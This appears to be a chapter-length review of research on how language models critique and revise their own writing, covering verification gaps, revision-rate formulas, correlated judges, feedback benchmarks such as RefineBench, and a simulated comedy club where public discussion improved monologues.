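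### When judging is easier than writing

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the intuition that judging is easier than writing into a formula. A generator f writes many texts, a verifier g scores them, and the program keeps or favours those with high scores. The generation-verification gap is the resulting gain in average quality:

gap(f, g) = J(f, weighted by g's scores) − J(f)

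Here J is the average true quality of the texts. In self-critique, f and g are the same model.

Suppose 40% of a model's drafts are good, and the model approves 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones when it checks them. From 100 drafts, it approves 32 good and 18 bad, so 64% of the approved drafts are good. The gap between the approved drafts and all drafts is 24 points. If the model approved good and bad drafts at the same rate, the expected gap would be zero, however many drafts it checked.

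The formula assumes that every text has a definite true quality. The drafts must also vary, since otherwise there is nothing to choose between, and the scores must be informative. A positive correlation between the weights and true quality on every task guarantees a gain. If the system then trains the model on the selected texts, the training must also reproduce their quality.

In experiments on mathematics problems, Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question and had models check their own answers. The smallest models gained nothing from this. Among larger models, with some ways of checking, the gain as a share of the room left for improvement grew with the computing power used in training. Most models also gained nothing on information retrieval, which fits the argument that a model would struggle to check a fact it doesn't know.

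When the researchers trained models repeatedly on their own selected answers, the gap fell to zero within a few rounds and the answers became less varied. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in a small model trained for 15 rounds on questions and answers it had generated. By round 3, its new material was no harder to predict than the previous round's. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and began to decline at round 9. This measure of predictability captures novelty rather than truth, but it gave an early warning that the loop was running out of new material.

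The assumptions are harder to meet in creative writing. Readers disagree, so "true quality" has to mean something like an average reaction, and the verifier may be barely informative. The general-purpose judges in *Beyond Correctness*, for instance, did little better than chance at predicting experts' preferences, so using one to choose between two similar drafts would hardly help.

### Keeping good drafts and repairing bad ones

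The generation-verification gap covers choosing among drafts, but a critic in a generate-and-revise loop must also help improve them. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish discrimination, the ability to evaluate and rank solutions, from critiquing, the ability to give useful advice, and having one ability doesn't guarantee having the other. For *RealCritic* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025), human reviewers examined critiques from an existing benchmark. In 26% of cases, the critique reached the right verdict on the solution but was of low quality, and in another 14.6% the critique was good but the verdict was wrong.

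Xie and colleagues describe critiquing with two probabilities. Let k be the chance that a revision keeps a good answer good, and r the chance that it repairs a bad one. If aₜ is the share of good answers after t revisions, then

aₜ₊₁ = k·aₜ + r·(1 − aₜ)

This is the calculation that explained why answer keys matter so much, now repeated over many rounds. The share stops changing when repairs and damage balance, at

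a* = r / (1 − k + r)

For example, a loop that keeps 90% of good answers and repairs 30% of bad ones settles at 75% good answers. It therefore helps a writer that starts at 10% and hurts one that starts at 95%. If the keep rate k equals the repair rate r, the quality of the previous draft has no effect, so each revision amounts to a new attempt.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) derives the same limit and shows that the distance from it is multiplied by k − r each round. The derivation assumes that the model sees only its latest answer and that the two rates stay constant. Its predictions closely matched the results of eight models over five rounds of asking the question again. But many loops break these assumptions. Self-Refine, for instance, shows the model every earlier draft.

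DeepSeek-R1's results on RefineBench, where it revised answers without being told what was wrong, show how the calculation works and how it can fail. Lee and colleagues found that in the first revision, 42.7% of answers stayed right, 2.6% became wrong, 1.4% became right and 53.3% stayed wrong. These percentages appear to count checklist items rather than whole answers, because the model met 44.8% of the items at the start but fully solved only 8.1% of the problems.

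The model therefore began with 45.3% right. It kept 42.7 of those 45.3 points, so k is about 0.943, and it repaired 1.4 of the other 54.7, so r is about 0.026. The limit is

0.026 / (0.057 + 0.026) ≈ 0.31

If the rates had held, the share of right answers would have fallen slowly from about 45% towards 31%, reaching about 41% after four revisions.

The rates changed in the second revision, when 19.1% of answers went from right to wrong and 8.1% went from wrong to right. That puts k at about 0.57 and r at about 0.14. The share of right answers dropped to about a third, and few answers changed after that. DeepSeek-R1 also produced about 70% less reasoning text after its first turn, so it was hardly repeating the same process each time. Rates from one revision can show whether accuracy is rising or falling, but they poorly predict how it will change over later revisions.

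### What better feedback changes

Xie and colleagues' own experiment shows how different kinds of feedback affect the two rates. A coding model solved 7.88% of a set of hard programming problems on its first attempt, then revised every program once. The last column gives a*, calculated from their results with the formula.

| Feedback | Repaired, % of all problems | Spoiled, % of all problems | Solved after revision | Limit if the rates held |
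|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-critique | 2.30 | 1.82 | 8.36% | 10% |
| Raw test results | 2.42 | 1.33 | 8.97% | 13% |
| Self-critique based on test results | 3.88 | 0.00 | 11.76% | 100% |
| Critique from a trained critic | 4.73 | 0.85 | 11.76% | 32% |

Self-critique alone repaired almost as many programs as raw test results did, but it broke nearly as many as it repaired. When the same model based its critique on test results, it repaired more and broke none. The test results therefore helped most when the model interpreted them.

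The limit of 100% is unrealistic and shows the danger of extrapolating from one round. Xie and colleagues ran the trained critic for three rounds, which allows a direct check. If the rates had stayed constant, 15.0% of problems would have been solved after the second round and 17.8% after the third. The actual figures were 14.2% and 15.2%, probably because the easiest repairs come first, leaving harder problems for later rounds.

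A loop can also revise only the drafts that the critic flags. Chen, Qu and Wang (2026), in *The Calibration Floor*, give a formula for the gain. If the critic flags a share s of the bad drafts and a share q of the good ones, the gain from one round is

(1 − a)·s·r − a·q·(1 − k)

A critic discriminates well when s is high and q is low. In DeepSeek-R1's first revision, both were effectively 1, and the score fell by 1.2 points. If the model had left about half of its right answers alone and still revised all of the wrong ones, its score would have stayed about the same.

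Chen and colleagues also warn that some apparent repairs are only changes in format. A scoring program may fail to find the answer in a first draft and mark it wrong, then find the same answer in the revision. In 12 tests where this was a real possibility, format effects generally outweighed changes in the answers themselves. In five tests of two much larger models, accuracy rose by as much as 27.5 points with no net gain from changed answers. A measured r may therefore reflect changes in format as well as better answers.

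### How many critics is a crowd?

If one critic is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to ask several and average their opinions. This works well when they make different mistakes. Suppose n critics each score a draft, their errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two critics have correlation ρ. The variance of their average score is

σ²·(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

Independent critics would have ρ = 0 and a variance of σ²/n. The group is therefore worth as much as

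n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent critics. With 29 critics and ρ = 0.6, a value chosen for illustration, this gives 29/17.8, or about 1.6. Five critics would already count as about 1.5, and an infinite number would count as 1/0.6, or about 1.7.

Measured correlations are mostly somewhat lower, but high enough to have a similar effect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers to decide whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models counted as about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never be unanimously wrong.

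Models from different companies can still make correlated errors, which limits the benefit of combining them. In Kohli's panel, the three most strongly correlated pairs were all of models from different developers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the problem may grow as models improve.

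These studies used questions with reference answers, and Kohli notes that correlations could differ for open-ended writing. *RoPoLL* (2026) is closer to that case, with 13 models rating the quality of chatbot responses. The average correlation between their ratings was 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on a third. If their errors were this correlated, any number of such judges would be equivalent to at most about 2.0 independent judges on the first two datasets and 1.4 on the third. But accurate judges should give similar scores, so the correlation between scores can overstate the correlation between errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains that ignoring the true answers can make an accurate judge look redundant.

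The effective number also depends on the panel's purpose. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 models counted as about two votes when the aim was to match a single correct label, and as 2.3 to 3.75 people when it was to reproduce the spread of human opinion. For a writer whose readers disagree, the spread may be more useful to know.

Another advantage of written criticism, which the formula misses, is that a single comment can be enough. Suppose each of 29 critics has a 10% chance of noticing a plot hole. The chance that at least one notices is about 95% if they are independent, but still 10% if they all think alike. The writer must then recognise the useful comment among the others, which again takes discrimination. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how hard that can be. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on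 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

### What personas can change

Developers often try to vary a crowd of agents by giving each one a persona, a description of a character to play. This matters most in systems like the comedy community, where every agent runs on the same model. In *More Is Not More* (2026), personas substantially widened the range of opinions from all seven models tested, and most of the gain came from the first step in persona detail. When the researchers split 20 personas into four groups, 59–82% of the types of opinion in each group appeared in no other group. Varied personas could therefore raise the chance that an agent notices the plot hole.

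It is less clear that personas make the average opinion more accurate. Rewording the prompt left Kohli's effective number almost unchanged, although Kohli did not test personas. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which made 21 judges by combining models and prompts, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. Adding a new prompt helped less than adding a new model family.

Lower correlation can even be misleading. Critics can look more diverse simply because each has become less reliable. Suppose their errors have a shared part with variance 0.6 and an individual part with variance 0.4, so ρ = 0.6. If personas triple the variance of the individual part, ρ falls to 0.33 and the effective number of 29 critics rises from 1.6 to 2.8. But the shared error is unchanged, and the variance of the critics' average score rises slightly, from 0.61 to 0.64.

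Personas can have drawbacks of this kind. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) found that personas made answers more expert in content and more faithful to professional procedure, but also increased fabrication and made all eight models worse at following instructions. A critic playing a veteran comedian may give more detailed advice but also invent an audience's reaction.

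By the information argument, a persona the model invents can draw out information the model already has about such people, but it can't reveal what the actual readers think. A persona based on interviews with those readers does add outside facts, because its description puts them in the context. The newsletter's writer, for example, would learn something from a simulated subscriber whose profile recorded the real subscriber's complaint about puns.

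## Revising the same draft with and without outside feedback

In the newsletter example, a subscriber's complaint about puns helps only if the writer acts on it. A revision can fail because the model doesn't identify what is wrong with its draft, or because it identifies the problem but doesn't fix it. Researchers tell these failures apart by having a model revise the same draft with and without outside feedback, or by giving it feedback they know is correct.

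### RefineBench: five turns with and without help

Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 difficult problems in 11 fields for RefineBench, including humanities essay questions from South Korean universities, questions from the California bar exam, and mathematics problems. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no questions. GPT-4.1 marks every answer against the checklist, and an answer passes only if it meets every item. After its first answer, a model has four more turns to revise.

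The table shows the percentage of problems that six of the 34 models passed on their first answer and on the fifth turn. The models revised their answers either with no hints (self-refinement) or with a list of failed items after each turn (guided refinement).

| Model | First answer | Fifth turn, self-refinement | Fifth turn, guided refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
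| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

Without feedback, no model's score rose by more than 2.6 points or fell by more than 2.5. With feedback, most large models eventually passed the great majority of problems, while the smallest models stayed far behind. A good first answer didn't guarantee good use of feedback. GPT-5 had the second-best first answers of all 34 models, but after guided refinement it scored below several models that had started well behind it.

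The models could end self-refinement whenever they judged their answer complete, and most did so around the third or fourth turn on average. Stopping early doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because models that kept going longer tended to score lower. Letting Gemini 2.5 Pro reason longer improved its answers, but didn't increase how much they improved from one turn to the next.

Self-refinement helped some models in some subjects. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. GPT-5 improved in mathematics but did poorly in law. Claude Sonnet 4 improved its answers to the AIME, a mathematics competition, but gained only 0.8 points on RefineBench.

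### How much of the gain comes from seeing the checklist?

In guided refinement, the same checklist supplies the feedback and determines the grade. Part of the rise to 94.7% therefore comes from the feedback revealing the grading criteria to the model before it revises.

Another experiment by Lee and colleagues helps show how large that part is. They gave two models the complete checklist but didn't report which items the draft had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 29.5% to 70.7% after one revision and reached 75.8% by the fifth turn. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 4.7% to 48.2%, compared with 69.7% in guided refinement. For both models, seeing the criteria closed about two-thirds of the gap between self-refinement and guided refinement.

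Lee and colleagues conclude that these models can revise but can't identify what needs fixing. That is probably true of many errors, but some of the "errors" may have been impossible to find by rereading, because a writer can't always know which points the marker wanted. Most of the checklists came from reference answers, so an item could give away part of the solution. Six experts judged 96.1% of sampled checklist items appropriate, but an appropriate criterion can still be hard to guess.

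A fairer test would put the checklist in the first prompt, as Huang and colleagues did with Self-Refine's concept lists. If first answers then passed about as often as revised ones, the benefit would come from better instructions rather than revision.

In a third experiment, the models saw only half of the checklist. They fixed most of the items they were shown but still did poorly on the rest. The feedback didn't make them more critical of the whole answer. If the same holds for stories, a comment on a weak ending won't help a model find a weak opening.

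### Feedback from another model

The strongest models in Lee and colleagues' tests date from 2025. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used RefineBench's free-form problems and five other benchmarks with two Qwen models, one of them new in 2026, but didn't repeat the comparison between self-refinement and guided refinement. Its critics were models given only the task and the draft, not the benchmark's answers.

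Each writer could revise a draft once. A model judge then compared the result with an answer the same writer had produced without feedback, so a score of 50% means no improvement. When the critic was a model that judged overall quality, the smaller writer averaged 48.0% and the larger one 46.9%. On story writing, they scored 50.5% and 48.0%. Outside feedback therefore did not help by itself.

Xu and colleagues got better results by testing the critic before using it. They took an answer, introduced a single flaw, such as an unsupported claim or a missing requirement, and checked whether the critic scored the original higher. They compared several critics on the type of flaw each handled worst, and chose the one that did best. This critic identified one weakness in each draft, and the program kept the revision only if the critic scored it higher than the draft.

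This method raised the averages to 59.0% and 57.2%, and the scores for stories to 62.8% and 63.9%. On one benchmark, the score fell from 58.3% to 50.8% when the researchers removed the revision step and kept only the lessons saved for later tasks. Most of the gain therefore came from revising the current draft.

But this critic's criteria may also have reflected some of the judge's preferences. Xu and colleagues derived some of those criteria by comparing the writer's answers with those of a stronger model, and for the larger writer, that stronger model also judged the final results. This can't fully explain the gains, because the smaller writer gained slightly more and its criteria came from a different model.

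### Complaints from users

A user's complaint can contain information that neither the model that wrote the draft nor another model has. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how much such complaints help, using both planted errors and complaints from real conversations.

For the planted errors, they started with good answers to 500 hard requests, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty copies of each answer by swapping a cause with its effect, removing an essential detail, replacing a name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, a database command meant to delete inactive accounts loses its condition and would delete every account. The model also wrote a short, casual complaint like one a user might type.

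The real data came from 1,000 cases in which a user expressed dissatisfaction with an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues left out complaints that reflected only one person's wishes, such as an objection that a requested pasta recipe should have been vegan.

Two models, Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B, revised each faulty answer once with the complaint and once without it. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then checked whether each revision resolved the problem. The figures give the percentage of problems resolved.

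| Type of complaint | Gemini 3 Flash, without → with | Qwen3-8B, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 86.3 → 95.6 | 49.2 → 80.8 |
| Real complaints | 70 → 89 | 26 → 53 |

Gemini found most of the planted errors on its own, which left less for the complaint to add. Qwen gained more because it had missed more. (The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for Qwen on the planted errors, 42.7% and 77.9%, but the gain is similar.)

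More detailed complaints also helped more. Complaints that explained how to fix a planted error added about 9 points for Gemini and 32 for Qwen. In a smaller test, complaints that only described the problem added about 6 and 17 points, and those that only said the answer was wrong added about 3 and 10. Roughly a third of the benefit may therefore come from learning that there is an error.

As in RefineBench, the grading and the feedback were based on the same information. The grader checked whether the revision had addressed the complaint. This is reasonable for planted errors, where the complaint describes a known fault, and the grader's verdicts agreed well with a human's (κ = 0.81). Agreement was much lower for real complaints (κ = 0.24). Users can also be mistaken, so a revision that follows a complaint isn't always better. The gains on real data are therefore less certain than those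 on planted errors.

### Why the creative-writing results were left out

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also planted errors in answers to 250 creative-writing requests, but they moved those results to an appendix because the errors often did not make the writing wrong. People who checked samples found that 92.2% of the altered answers to hard requests were invalid, compared with 59.4% of the altered creative pieces.

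The appendix gives results for both kinds of request combined. Resolution rates rose from 77.1% to 96.9% for Gemini and from 40.4% to 76.7% for Qwen. If every request counts equally, these averages imply that Gemini's rate on creative writing alone rose from about 59% to 99% and Qwen's from about 23% to 69%. Creative writing would then show the largest gains from feedback in the experiment.

But these gains don't mean the stories improved. Suppose a planted "error" moves a story from Lisbon to Porto. The writer has no reason to change the city back until somebody complains, and then it can easily do so. The score rises because the writer followed an instruction, though the story may have been just as good before. Any study that measures how often a writer acts on comments has this problem when the comments are matters of taste.

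### Repairs that a judge overlooked

A judge comparing whole answers did not always choose the revisions that resolved more problems. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose between the revisions made with and without feedback, this time without showing it the complaint. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions of planted errors, it chose the version made without feedback in 37.8% of comparisons and the version made with feedback in 27.2%, with the rest ties. For real complaints, the figures were 55.4% and 32.5%.

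Some of these choices may be reasonable, because when both revisions fixed the error, the one made without feedback could be better in other ways. The researchers therefore looked only at pairs in which just the revision with feedback fixed the problem. For planted errors, the judge picked that revision in 54.6% of Gemini's pairs and 80.9% of Qwen's. For real complaints, the figures were 34% and 54%, respectively.

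Part of the explanation seems to be that models overlook the same errors when judging as when writing. Judging Qwen's pairs, Gemini 3 Flash picked the repaired answer 87.7% of the time if it had been able to fix the problem without help, and 72.2% if it had needed the complaint.

Style may also have skewed the judge's choices. The judge chose the original answer in 97–99% of comparisons with its faulty copy, which differed only in the planted error. But two separate revisions differ in many other ways, and a larger share of the changes made without feedback were to tone, concision and formatting.

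The 34% figure may exaggerate the failure, since the grader's low agreement with human checks suggests that it mislabelled some of the real cases. Even so, researchers who rely only on a model judge could conclude that outside feedback is useless when in fact the judge missed the repair.

### Correct feedback and answers that stay wrong

If a model receives feedback and still gives a bad answer, the feedback may have been poor. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this possibility in *Feedback Friction* by giving the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer to each problem and, where one existed, a worked solution. Whenever a model got a problem wrong, the critic read its attempt and explained the mistake without revealing the answer. The model had up to ten attempts at each problem.

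Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME problems when it received explanations and 46.7% when it learned only that its answers were wrong, a difference of eight problems.

Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and all the models levelled off below the score they would have reached by acting on all the sound feedback. On the AIME problems, even the best models stopped 15–25 points short of that score, and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, 3–8 points short.

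Jiang, Zhang and colleagues then had another model classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 had failed to correct. Claude had not used clear, accurate feedback in 63–100% of these cases, depending on the test and version. Poor feedback accounted for at most 31%.

The most surprising failures came on multiple-choice questions, where models often kept returning to the same one or two options. MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, has four options per question, so a model that crossed off each rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt at the latest, even without understanding the feedback.

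Raising the randomness of the output helped little. Generating 25 answers and discarding any already marked wrong worked better, but scores still fell short of the target.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues call this pattern resistance to feedback. They found no consistent link between it and the model's confidence, the popularity of the topic or the number of reasoning steps. Different models also got stuck on different questions. Some of the failures may have occurred simply because the problem was too hard. A hint about a competition problem leaves much of the work to the model, which may understand the hint but be unable to complete the solution.

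### When the remedy is as simple as cutting ten words

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used tasks where it was easier to say how to fix a draft. A text might need an exact number of words, certain words in certain places, or a set number of sentences that avoid forbidden words. After each draft, a program reported every violation. For length, it gave the current word count, the target and the number of words to add or remove. The models had eight revisions to meet all the requirements.

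Averaged over three types of task, the 19 models' success rates ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with Claude Opus 5 at 99.0%. Among the other models, larger ones did not always succeed more often. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases, slightly more than the 70B version and much more than Qwen3 32B, at 56.0%.

These figures include drafts that were right the first time, and every model received feedback. They therefore measure how often a model succeeds with complete feedback, but not how much the feedback added.

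To test whether stronger models succeed because they start from better drafts, Jiang, Liu and colleagues had different models revise the same drafts on 240 of the exact-length tasks. Starting from Llama 3.1 8B's drafts, Llama succeeded in 76.2% of cases, Gemma 2 9B in 33.8%, Qwen3 14B in 17.1% and GLM-4 9B in 12.9%. Llama succeeded in 81.2–85.4% of cases when revising the other models' drafts, whereas those models succeeded in only 8.3–25.4% when revising their own. The difference in success therefore came from how well each model revised.

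The researchers also asked ten models to lengthen or shorten fixed texts by various amounts, and the results differed by model. Some changed the length by too little, and some were better at adding words than removing them. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged when asked for anywhere from 10 fewer words to 20 more.

The near-perfect scores of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 show that strong models can act reliably on exact feedback about a short text. Longer tasks with many rules are harder. *CCTU* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 200 tasks that involved using software tools. Each task had about seven kinds of constraint, such as a limit on the number of tool calls. A program checked every step and gave detailed feedback on violations. Claude Opus 4.6 corrected 65.4% of its errors, no other model corrected 60%, and OpenAI's o3 corrected only 18.6%.

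The tool-use results also measure avoiding errors separately from repairing them. With extended reasoning, GPT-5.2 completed 18.2% of tasks without breaking any rule, compared with 14.8% for Claude Opus 4.6. When Ye and colleagues also counted tasks in which the model broke a rule and then corrected itself, Claude led by 34.2% to 24.5%.

### Getting stuck on an earlier draft

A model that doesn't fix its draft often writes the same one again. In an experiment by Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 79–90% of failed attempts, depending on the type of task, contained an exact copy of an earlier draft. Between 49% and 71% ended with three identical drafts in a row.

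Models may repeat themselves because they copy old drafts that remain in the context. Jiang, Liu and colleagues tested this by restarting stuck attempts from the same draft and feedback, with or without the earlier conversation. On exact-length tasks, removing the conversation made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to write something new at the next step, and GLM-4 9B 49 points more likely. But their final success rates rose by only 11 and 5 points, respectively, so writing something new was not enough to ensure success. For other models and tasks, removing the conversation sometimes made repetition worse.

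Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *In-Place Feedback*, tracked how different parts of an answer change over a conversation. They used logic puzzles in which the model fills in a grid, so they could check every cell after every turn. They measured how many correct cells the model kept, how many wrong cells it fixed when the feedback mentioned them, and how many it fixed when the feedback did not. The first measure is the keep rate from the keep-and-repair model, and the other two split the repair rate by whether the feedback mentioned the wrong cell.

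The three small models in this test kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout, but they fixed fewer of the errors named in the feedback as the conversation grew longer. The share of unnamed errors they fixed eventually fell below 10%. Keeping the older turns in the context helped all three models preserve correct cells, but it made two of them fix even fewer unnamed errors.

Choi and colleagues propose editing the draft directly instead of commenting on it. The user corrects the faulty passage and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues writing from there. In an automated test on GPQA, Gemma 3 4B's final score was 53.2% with direct edits and 27.0% with ordinary comments. The model still scored 51.6% when it kept the whole conversation and received the edited draft as a new message, so the correction itself seems to have mattered more than clearing the context.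 The correction also gave the model more help than a comment would, because another model had already rewritten the faulty passage.

Choi and colleagues also had 15 people who had written academic papers revise model-written summaries of papers they knew. The participants rated direct editing above commenting on every question, including fatigue, and rated a mixture of the two highest. They complained that when they commented, the model repeated mistakes they had already pointed out, changed parts they hadn't criticised and undid edits they had accepted. These complaints match the failures in the puzzles. Participants still found comments useful when they knew what they wanted but not how to word it. The study is small and relies on participants' own ratings, but it is closer to everyday writing than the tests with answer keys.

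### Finding the fault and fixing it

On RefineBench, large models struggled mainly with finding their errors. They improved very little when they had to find the errors themselves, but they corrected most of their answers once they were told which items had failed, though some of those items were hard to guess. Gemini could also fix most of its remaining errors on real user complaints after someone pointed them out.

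Small models often failed at the repair as well. Llama 3.1 8B passed only 30.1% of RefineBench problems after four rounds of guidance. It was unusually good at adjusting the length of a text, though, so the ability to use feedback depends on the task. In *Feedback Friction* and *CCTU*, larger models also failed to act on feedback when the repair required difficult reasoning or many steps under strict rules.

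Comments on creative writing are often much less specific than a failed checklist item or a word count. "The ending feels flat" identifies a fault, but the writer still has to work out how to fix it. Success on exact tasks, such as cutting ten words on request, is weak evidence that a model can do that.

None of these experiments varied whether the feedback was public. The comments went only to the writer, whether they came from a checklist, a program, another model or a user. To test the effect of making feedback public, researchers would have to give two writers the same comments and let other agents read and discuss them in only one case.

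## The comedy experiment: public discussion as memory

Hong and colleagues came closer to such a test with their simulated stand-up comedy club. In one version, critics and audience members publicly discussed every performance, and performers saw some of the comments before writing on a later topic. The other version had no discussion. Human raters preferred the monologue from the version with discussion in 75.6% of pairs. This is good evidence that the discussion helped in some way, but the two versions differed in much more than whether feedback was public.

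### One round at the club

The club has five performers, three critics, 26 audience members and a host called Jordan. Each agent has a persona. Emma performs dark social satire, Max wants his material to go viral, and Richard mocks the corporate jargon of an office job he came to despise. The audience includes factory workers, a retired nurse, a small business owner who dislikes political criticism and a fan of extreme dark humour. Some of the characters know each other. Max's sister is in the audience, and so is the husband of Alice, another performer.

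A round of the version with discussion works like this:

1. Jordan announces a topic.
2. Each performer writes one monologue about it.
3. The critics post reviews, and a free discussion follows.
4. The program logs every post and groups the posts into threads.
5. A filter picks out informative reactions, which go into a shared database.
6. In later rounds, the program searches the database and adds some of the stored discussion to the performers' context before they write.

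The threads preserve who replied to whom. An agent can choose which thread to join. If it names another agent but no thread, its reply goes into the thread where that agent last posted in the same round. Any other post starts a new thread.

The baseline has the same performers and topics but no discussion, so its memory stays empty. In the earlier notation, performers draw monologues from W(x, m) in the discussion version and from W(x) in the baseline.

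Performers never revise, so every monologue in both versions is a first attempt at its topic. If performers had rewritten their work after the discussion, only the version with discussion would have had second drafts, and rewriting alone might have explained any improvement.

In the published experiment, raters compared two monologues by the same performer on the same topic, one from the version with discussion and one from the version without. George Mason University's *Why did the AI agent cross the road?* (2026), a news article about the project, could be read as describing a comparison of work before and after feedback. It describes performers writing two scripts in sequence, with or without a discussion in between, and evaluators preferring the second script from the version with discussion.

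### How old comments reach a new monologue

The database finds comments by meaning rather than by exact wording. It stores each text with an embedding, a long list of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Databases of this kind commonly compare a search query q with a stored comment c by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom removes the effect of the lists' overall size. The score is close to 1 when the two texts have nearly the same meaning and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The program can then pick the comments with the highest scores. Hong and colleagues also limit the memory's size, so a performer sees only a selection of past discussion.

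This kind of search affects which advice a performer gets. If the new topic is office birthdays, a search by topic would easily find a comment about an earlier routine on office email. It would be less likely to find a remark that a bird-watching routine went on too long after its best line, even if that advice were more useful. Gallego's method reduces this problem by turning comments into general rules before saving them.

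### What the raters preferred

The club ran for 50 rounds, which gave 250 pairs of monologues. Five raters read each pair in random order, chose the text they preferred and scored both texts from 1 to 5 on 15 questions. Hong and colleagues also shuffled the pairs, so that tiredness or practice would not affect early and late rounds differently.

The discussion version received 70.1% of the individual votes and won the majority in 189 of the 250 pairs. It won 73 pairs unanimously, 50 by four votes to one and 66 by three to two. The baseline won none unanimously, nine by four to one and 52 by three to two. A single vote decided 47% of the pairs.

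If discussion had had the same 70.1% chance of winning each vote in every pair, it would have won about 84% of all pairs, including 17% of all pairs unanimously. It actually won fewer pairs overall but won 29% unanimously. Discussion therefore seems to have helped a lot in some cases and little or not at all in others.

The table gives the average scores on 11 of the 15 questions. Hong and colleagues calculated the differences before rounding.

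| Quality | Baseline | Discussion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made the rater laugh | 2.33 | 2.85 | +0.52 |
| The comic turn felt justified | 2.63 | 3.12 | +0.49 |
| Offered a new way of seeing something | 2.47 | 2.92 | +0.45 |
| Clear intent | 3.06 | 3.34 | +0.27 |
| Memorable | 2.34 | 2.81 | +0.46 |
| Worth sharing with a friend | 2.05 | 2.48 | +0.44 |
| Aggressive humour | 2.26 | 2.69 | +0.42 |
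| Self-defeating humour | 1.93 | 2.18 | +0.25 |
| Friendly humour | 2.51 | 2.59 | +0.08 |
| Self-enhancing humour | 1.85 | 1.90 | +0.05 |
| Pressure to make a moral judgment | 1.61 | 1.76 | +0.16 |

Averaged over six questions, the gain in craft and clarity was 0.44 points. The gain in social response, which covers memorability, sharing and the appeal of the speaker, was 0.42. The improvements were consistent, but the monologues were still not very funny. They scored 2.85 for laughter, just below the scale's midpoint of "neutral" or "somewhat".

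Two routines about the "Reply All" button illustrate the difference. In the baseline, the performer compares a chain of emails to smoke signals, then to a wildfire, and then imagines people born with the button glued to their fingers. In the discussion version, the performer imagines an HR manager in a bunker who invented the button to unite coworkers in rage, and keeps to that idea until the punchline. Hong and colleagues see this pattern in many of the preferred monologues, which establish a premise early, escalate it in one direction and end decisively.

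They chose these excerpts as illustrations and present them without the comments the performers had retrieved, so it is unclear whether any critic had advised sticking to one premise. A comment giving that advice, followed by monologues that took it, would be much more direct evidence that feedback caused the change.

The improvement does not seem to depend on one performer. Emma's discussion monologues won 86% of their pairs, while Alice's and Leo's had the lowest win rates, at 68%. Hong and colleagues found no statistically reliable differences between performers in craft or social response.

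### How far the raters agreed

Two raters agreed on which text was better 62% of the time, compared with about 50% expected by chance (κ = 0.237). Agreement on the ratings appears much higher. Hong and colleagues averaged the difference between each rater's scores for the two texts over all 15 questions and obtained an intraclass correlation of 0.71. They rely mainly on the ratings and conclude that the raters agreed on which qualities had improved even when they disagreed on which text was better.

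But the 0.71 is the reliability of five raters' average, which corresponds to about 0.33 for a single rater. With only two choices, κ behaves much like a single-rater correlation, so it is fairer to compare the votes' 0.24 with the ratings' 0.33. The ratings are also averaged over 15 questions, which gives them an advantage by removing some of the noise. They were probably more consistent than the votes, but by much less than the reported figures suggest.

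The 0.71 figure also doesn't show that the raters could tell the qualities apart. Someone who likes a monologue may rate it higher on insight, language and memorability alike. The groups of questions on craft and on social response had almost the same reliability, 0.69, and almost the same gain. This could mean that discussion improved both, or that both mostly reflect how much the raters liked the text.

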